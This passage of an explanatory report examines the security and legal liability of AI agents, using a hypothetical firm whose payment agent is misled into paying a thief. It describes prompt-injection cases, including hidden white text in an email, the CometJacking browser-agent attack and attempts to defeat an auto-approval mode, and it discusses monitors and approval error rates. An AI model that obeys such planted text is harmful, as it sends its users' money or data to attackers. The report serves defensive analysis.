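Suppose an employee asks the agent to compare quotes from three paper suppliers and order from the best. One quote describes its sender as the most trusted name in the trade. If that praise leads the quarantined model to rank the wrong supplier first, the program orders from that supplier. The interpreter has no unauthorised call to block, because the employee asked for an order from the top-ranked supplier. As Qu and colleagues point out, isolation can't solve this because the agent has to read the quotes to rank them. CaMeL's protection also depends on its tools being trustworthy, so a fraudulent account validator could still redirect a payment if a developer had approved it as a trusted source.

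A false fact can satisfy all four properties. Judgement integrity covers only added text that is irrelevant to the task, and an account number is relevant. If Northfield's record is out of date, an agent with perfect judgement integrity will follow the employee's instruction, take the number from a permitted source, call a tool that works as described and pay the wrong account. Kolluri and colleagues similarly accept that tracking information flow can't guarantee safety against a model's inventions or misreadings. They conclude that such tracking can replace human approval as a defence against attacks but not in general.

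### The error rate of approval

A person who approves actions can also fail as a safeguard. If m is the share of wrong requests that the approver lets through, m replaces P(not stopped) in the formula for expected harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, so the number of requests matters as well as the care given to each. Costa and colleagues add that attackers can try to manipulate the approver.

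Kolluri and colleagues ran four agents on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and counted the approvals needed in the tasks that each agent completed.

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a call breaks a label policy | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, which also tells the model the policies | About 17 | 59.1% |

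The last column also suggests that the usual comparison between defended and undefended agents may be unfair. Undefended agents are normally scored as if they could act without asking anyone. If a firm would insist on approving each payment, the fair comparison is with the first row, and by that comparison the label-based agents finish more work on their own. Prudentia needed no approvals in a separate test on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, where the tasks did not depend on untrusted text.

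Fewer requests should mean more attention for each. As an illustration, take an employee who can examine 20 requests a day carefully, catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones among those, and approves the rest unread. With 17 requests a day, m is 10 per cent. With 48, it is

1 − 0.9 × 20/48 ≈ 63 per cent

Prudentia further reduces approval requests by letting a person endorse a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. A to-do list of ten items needs one decision instead of ten. But an endorsement marks the whole document as trusted. An employee who endorsed the September email without seeing its white text would allow every later payment the text specified. A separate approval request for each payment would at least show the employee the thief's account number.

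Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people judge every request correctly, so their figures measure how much approving people do, not how accurately they do it. A firm could measure accuracy by mixing false payment requests in with the real ones and blocking them at a later step. If an employee approved 12 of 60 false requests, the estimate of m would be 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 12 to 32. Without such a test, a firm that has a person approve every payment does not know how often that check fails. Some users also stop approving individual actions altogether, as Anthropic found among experienced users of Claude Code.

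An automatic classifier can take over part of the work, and it has an error rate too. Used as a first filter, the attention-based detector by Gao and colleagues, which caught 93.4 per cent of unauthorised calls, would send an employee about 67 of every 1,000 ordinary calls instead of all of them. The other 6.6 per cent of unauthorised calls would go through with nobody looking. If the employee misses a share m′ of the unauthorised calls that the filter passes on, the combined miss rate is

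1 − 0.934 × (1 − m′)

Suppose an employee who reviews every call misses half of the wrong ones. The filter is an improvement only if the employee misses fewer than about 46 per cent of the wrong calls that the filter flags. That seems achievable, because the employee would have only one-fifteenth as many calls to review.

The 93.4 per cent figure may not hold against an attacker who has studied the detector, just as the clean test result of Claude Code's auto mode did not hold against Rehberger's targeted attempts. The label policies in FIDES and Prudentia have an advantage because their rules for when to ask a person are fixed, and the wording of an email cannot change them. A detector of unauthorised calls would also allow a payment to Northfield's old account, because the employee did ask the agent to pay Northfield.

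## Who authorised the action and who answers for it

When Harbour Design's agent pays a thief, the bank receives an ordinary payment order under the firm's login. It would receive the same order if the employee had typed in the thief's account number, or if the agent had made the number up. The bank can check the login and the balance, but neither shows who chose the payee.

### What a service can tell about its caller

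Most services use credentials to identify who is making a request, and an agent usually works with its user's credentials. *Delegating to Machines*, a set of slides on the law of AI agents, describes an attack called CometJacking, in which one click on a malicious link makes a browser agent steal data from services the user has connected. To those services, the agent's requests would appear to come from the logged-in user.

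Let E be everything the service receives. If E looks the same whether the user chose the action or planted text did, it leaves the odds unchanged:

P(planted | E) / P(user's choice | E) = P(planted) / P(user's choice)

A bank can do better when a payment is unusual, such as the first one to a new account. But genuine first payments are common too.

Many services can't tell when an agent is using them. Amazon has made this complaint about two shopping agents: Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, and Muse, Meta's assistant. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that Comet allegedly failed to disclose when it was shopping for a real person. Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon claims that Muse does not identify itself while browsing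 and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta maintains that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them.

Both sides also have commercial reasons for their positions. An agent that identifies itself is easier to block. Agents bypass Amazon's advertising, which earned about $68.6 billion in 2025 according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, and Amazon has its own purchasing agent. Companies won't adopt a technical standard for identifying agents just because one exists.

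### Agent identities, delegated tokens and signed mandates

One proposal is to give each agent its own identity. The agent's operator publishes a public key, the agent signs each web request with the matching private key, and the service uses the public key to confirm who sent the request. This is much stronger evidence than the browser name included in a request, which any program can fake. But a signature doesn't show whether the user authorised the request, because an agent that has obeyed instructions hidden in an email still signs its requests the same way.

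A delegated token also names the person the agent works for. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, allows a token with these fields:

`{"sub": "employee@harbour.example", "act": {"sub": "accounts-agent"}}`

The first `sub` identifies the employee, and `act` identifies the agent acting for them. If that agent hands the work to a second agent, the new token can list both agents. Under the standard, services are to base access only on the person and the current agent, and to treat earlier agents in the chain as information. A token issued in the morning can show that the employee delegated access to payments, but not that they wanted a particular payment that afternoon.

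In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the user authorises each purchase by signing a mandate, a digital statement of what the agent may buy. The user signs the final basket and price if present, or signs conditions in advance if they will be away, such as a price limit and an expiry date. The agent then buys when it finds an offer that meets those conditions.

The service then checks the signature σ on the mandate m with the user's public key K:

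Verify(K, m, σ) = true

This result shows that somebody with the private key signed m and that nobody has altered it since. Suppose m reads "pay EUR 4,800 to NP-9920 for invoice 2041", and the employee signed it because of the forged email. The signature is evidence that the employee consented to the payment, but not that NP-9920 belongs to Northfield Paper.

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves unproved |
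|---|---|---|
| User's own credentials | The caller has the login | Whether a person or an agent is calling |
| Agent identity | Which operator's agent sent the request | Whom it acts for, and why it made the request |
| Delegated token | The user gave this agent this kind of access | That the user wanted this action |
| Mandate for one purchase | The user's key signed this payee and amount | That the user read it, and that the details are true |
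| Mandate with conditions | The user's key signed the limits | That this purchase is what the user had in mind |

Checking the account number itself requires an outside record. Since October 2025, EU law has required banks in the euro area to compare the payee's name with the account holder's before a transfer. This check would catch an account in the thief's own name, if the agent or the employee stopped at the warning, but not Northfield's old account, which is in the right name.

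### Where the loss falls

Paying a thief does not normally settle Harbour Design's debt to Northfield, so the firm still owes EUR 4,800. Harbour Design, which deployed the agent, therefore bears the loss at first but can try to recover it from others.

| Party | Argument for making them pay | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Approved the payment | Asked for the real supplier to be paid, and agents rarely pass on their doubts |
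| Northfield Paper | Let a thief into its mailbox | Harbour Design could have telephoned |
| Tool provider | Its tool returned a false account number | May be a fraudster nobody can find |
| Bank | Sent the money | Carried out a valid order |
| Model developer | The model obeyed text it should have ignored | Contracts usually limit liability, and the cause is hard to prove |

The permissions Harbour Design gave the agent would count against it in most of these claims. PocketOS and Railway similarly disagreed over who was responsible for a token with too much access.

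American courts sometimes judge carelessness by a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost B is less than the expected loss it would prevent:

B < P × L

Here P is the probability of the loss and L is its size. Under the earlier assumptions, paying the invoice without review has an expected loss of EUR 24. If a ten-minute call costs EUR 5 and catches every wrong number, skipping it looks careless. For a EUR 500 invoice, the expected loss is EUR 2.50, and the firm could reasonably skip the call.

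The model developer can take precautions that its customers cannot. If better training cut the rate at which the model adopts wrong records from 50 to 40 per cent, it would save EUR 4.80 per invoice of this size, or EUR 4.8 million over a million invoices. The developer would have less incentive to pay for that training if deploying firms bore every loss, and firms would have less reason to check by telephone if the developer bore every loss. This favours sharing losses according to what each party could have prevented, although that requires evidence about what went wrong.

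Nobody can shift the loss to the AI agent. *Delegating to Machines* explains that nobody can sue an AI system, and that the Third Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, requires an "agent" to be a person with legal capacity. California's AB 316 also prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation on other grounds.

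The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a developer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates only individuals, for injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, so it would not help a firm that had paid a thief or lost a business database.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada: a company's chatbot gets the rules wrong

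In the best-known early case, a chatbot gave false information but took no action. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation over a wrong answer its chatbot gave a customer, and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The chatbot's answer had linked to the correct policy. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal rejected this argument, saying that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that a customer had no reason to trust one page of the site more than another.

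This is a small-claims decision, so other courts don't have to follow it. It also protects an outsider who relied on a company's software. If Harbour Design's agent told Northfield that an invoice was paid, Northfield could use the same reasoning to hold the firm to that statement. But if the agent sends the firm's money to a thief, the decision doesn't give the firm anyone to claim against.

### Amazon v. Perplexity: who accesses the website

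Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is about whether an agent had permission to enter a website, rather than a mistaken purchase. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional agent called the Assistant, which can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025. It accused Perplexity of covertly accessing customers' accounts, creating security risks and ignoring requests to stop, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

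A district judge ordered Perplexity off Amazon's site in March 2026. PYMNTS reports that the court held that Amazon's written demand to stop ended any right of access Perplexity could claim through its users, relying on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier case about a service that used its customers' logins. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order before it took effect.

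The appeal depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year. At the hearing in June, one judge asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a report that Stockopedia carried.

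On 4 August the court cancelled the order without answering that question. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* how the judges traced the Assistant's steps. The browser on the user's computer requests and displays Amazon's pages. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The court held that Perplexity does not enter Amazon's computers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person", so it is the user who accesses the site.

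The reasoning depends on how the software is built. If an agent opened Amazon's pages from its developer's servers, a court might well treat the developer as the one entering the site.

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as saying it did not address whether Perplexity could escape liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (civil claims for harm). The ruling therefore doesn't settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks where the decision leaves users, since Amazon might now bring claims against them. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, so a shopper could break a contract by sending an agent, even if the agent does exactly what they asked.

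Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and, Constantin reports, accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that server evidence contradicts. In the latest ruling, from around 1 December, the district judge dismissed part of the amended case but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). No court has yet decided the case on its merits.

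### What public bodies have done

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes standards that companies mostly adopt voluntarily. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for evidence on the security of AI agents, and in February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Also in February, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, asking how existing standards, including OAuth, could distinguish agents from people, link an agent to the person it acts for and log what it does. The paper proposed a demonstration project and set no requirements.

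Duties under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, depend mainly on what a system is for, and the Act has no separate category for agents. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, will have to design them for human oversight and automatic logging once those duties take effect. Organisations that use such systems will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. An agent that pays a small firm's invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so these rules would not require Harbour Design to keep a log. The Act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but this duty does not cover an agent's dealings with a bank's payment software.

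Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions in advance and to make named people accountable for it. In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority advised businesses that they are responsible under consumer law for what their AI agents do, even when another company supplied the agent. This is close to the tribunal's position in Moffatt. Both protect the customers of a firm that uses an agent, and leave the firm and its suppliers to divide the loss by contract.

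### What the log has to contain

These rules are hard to apply if nobody can reconstruct what happened. Syed and colleagues list inadequate audit trails among the governance failures of agents, along with harm for which nobody can identify a liable party. An investigator would need four kinds of record to trace a payment to NP-9920.

| Record | At Harbour Design | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
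| Inputs | The full text the model received, including white text | A planted instruction |
| Provenance | NP-9920 came from the email of 28 September, through the supplier database | A forged or outdated source |
| Authorisation | The employee's request, the token, the rule applied, and what any approver saw | A payment nobody requested, or an approval without the relevant facts |
| Action | The call as the model wrote it, the call as the harness executed it, and the bank's reply | A forged or repeated call |

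The log should also record the versions of the model and the harness. Without them, nobody can rerun the agent from the moment before the mistake.

The agent must not be able to rewrite the log. One common protection links each record to the one before it through a hash, a short code calculated from the text:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ recordₖ)

The sign ‖ joins the previous hash and the new record end to end. If somebody alters an old record, its hash and all the later ones no longer match. Harbour Design would have to store the latest hash where the agent has no access, or an intruder could recalculate the whole chain. An intact chain shows only that the records are unchanged, so it can still contain an account number that was false when recorded.

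Current products record agents' actions better than the provenance of those actions. OpenAI's kit for building agents records model outputs, tool calls and handovers between agents by default. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software logs, has draft conventions for agents that make recording the arguments and results of tool calls optional, because they may contain sensitive data. A developer who leaves them out will know that the agent called `send_payment` but not which account it paid.

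Even a complete trace of one session may not show where an argument came from. If an earlier session had copied NP-9920 from an email into the database, an investigator searching the later session's trace for the number would find only the database entry. A developer who uses CaMeL could save its source tags with each call, but the database would also have to keep them between sessions.

When an agent works across several companies' systems, no single log covers the whole action. HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence, says the records may be split between the user's device, the user's account and the AI provider's systems. In the Perplexity case, Amazon can log the requests that reach its site, but the screenshots and instructions pass between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. A shopper who wanted to prove that a planted instruction caused the agent to make a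 purchase might need records from Amazon, Perplexity and their own computer.
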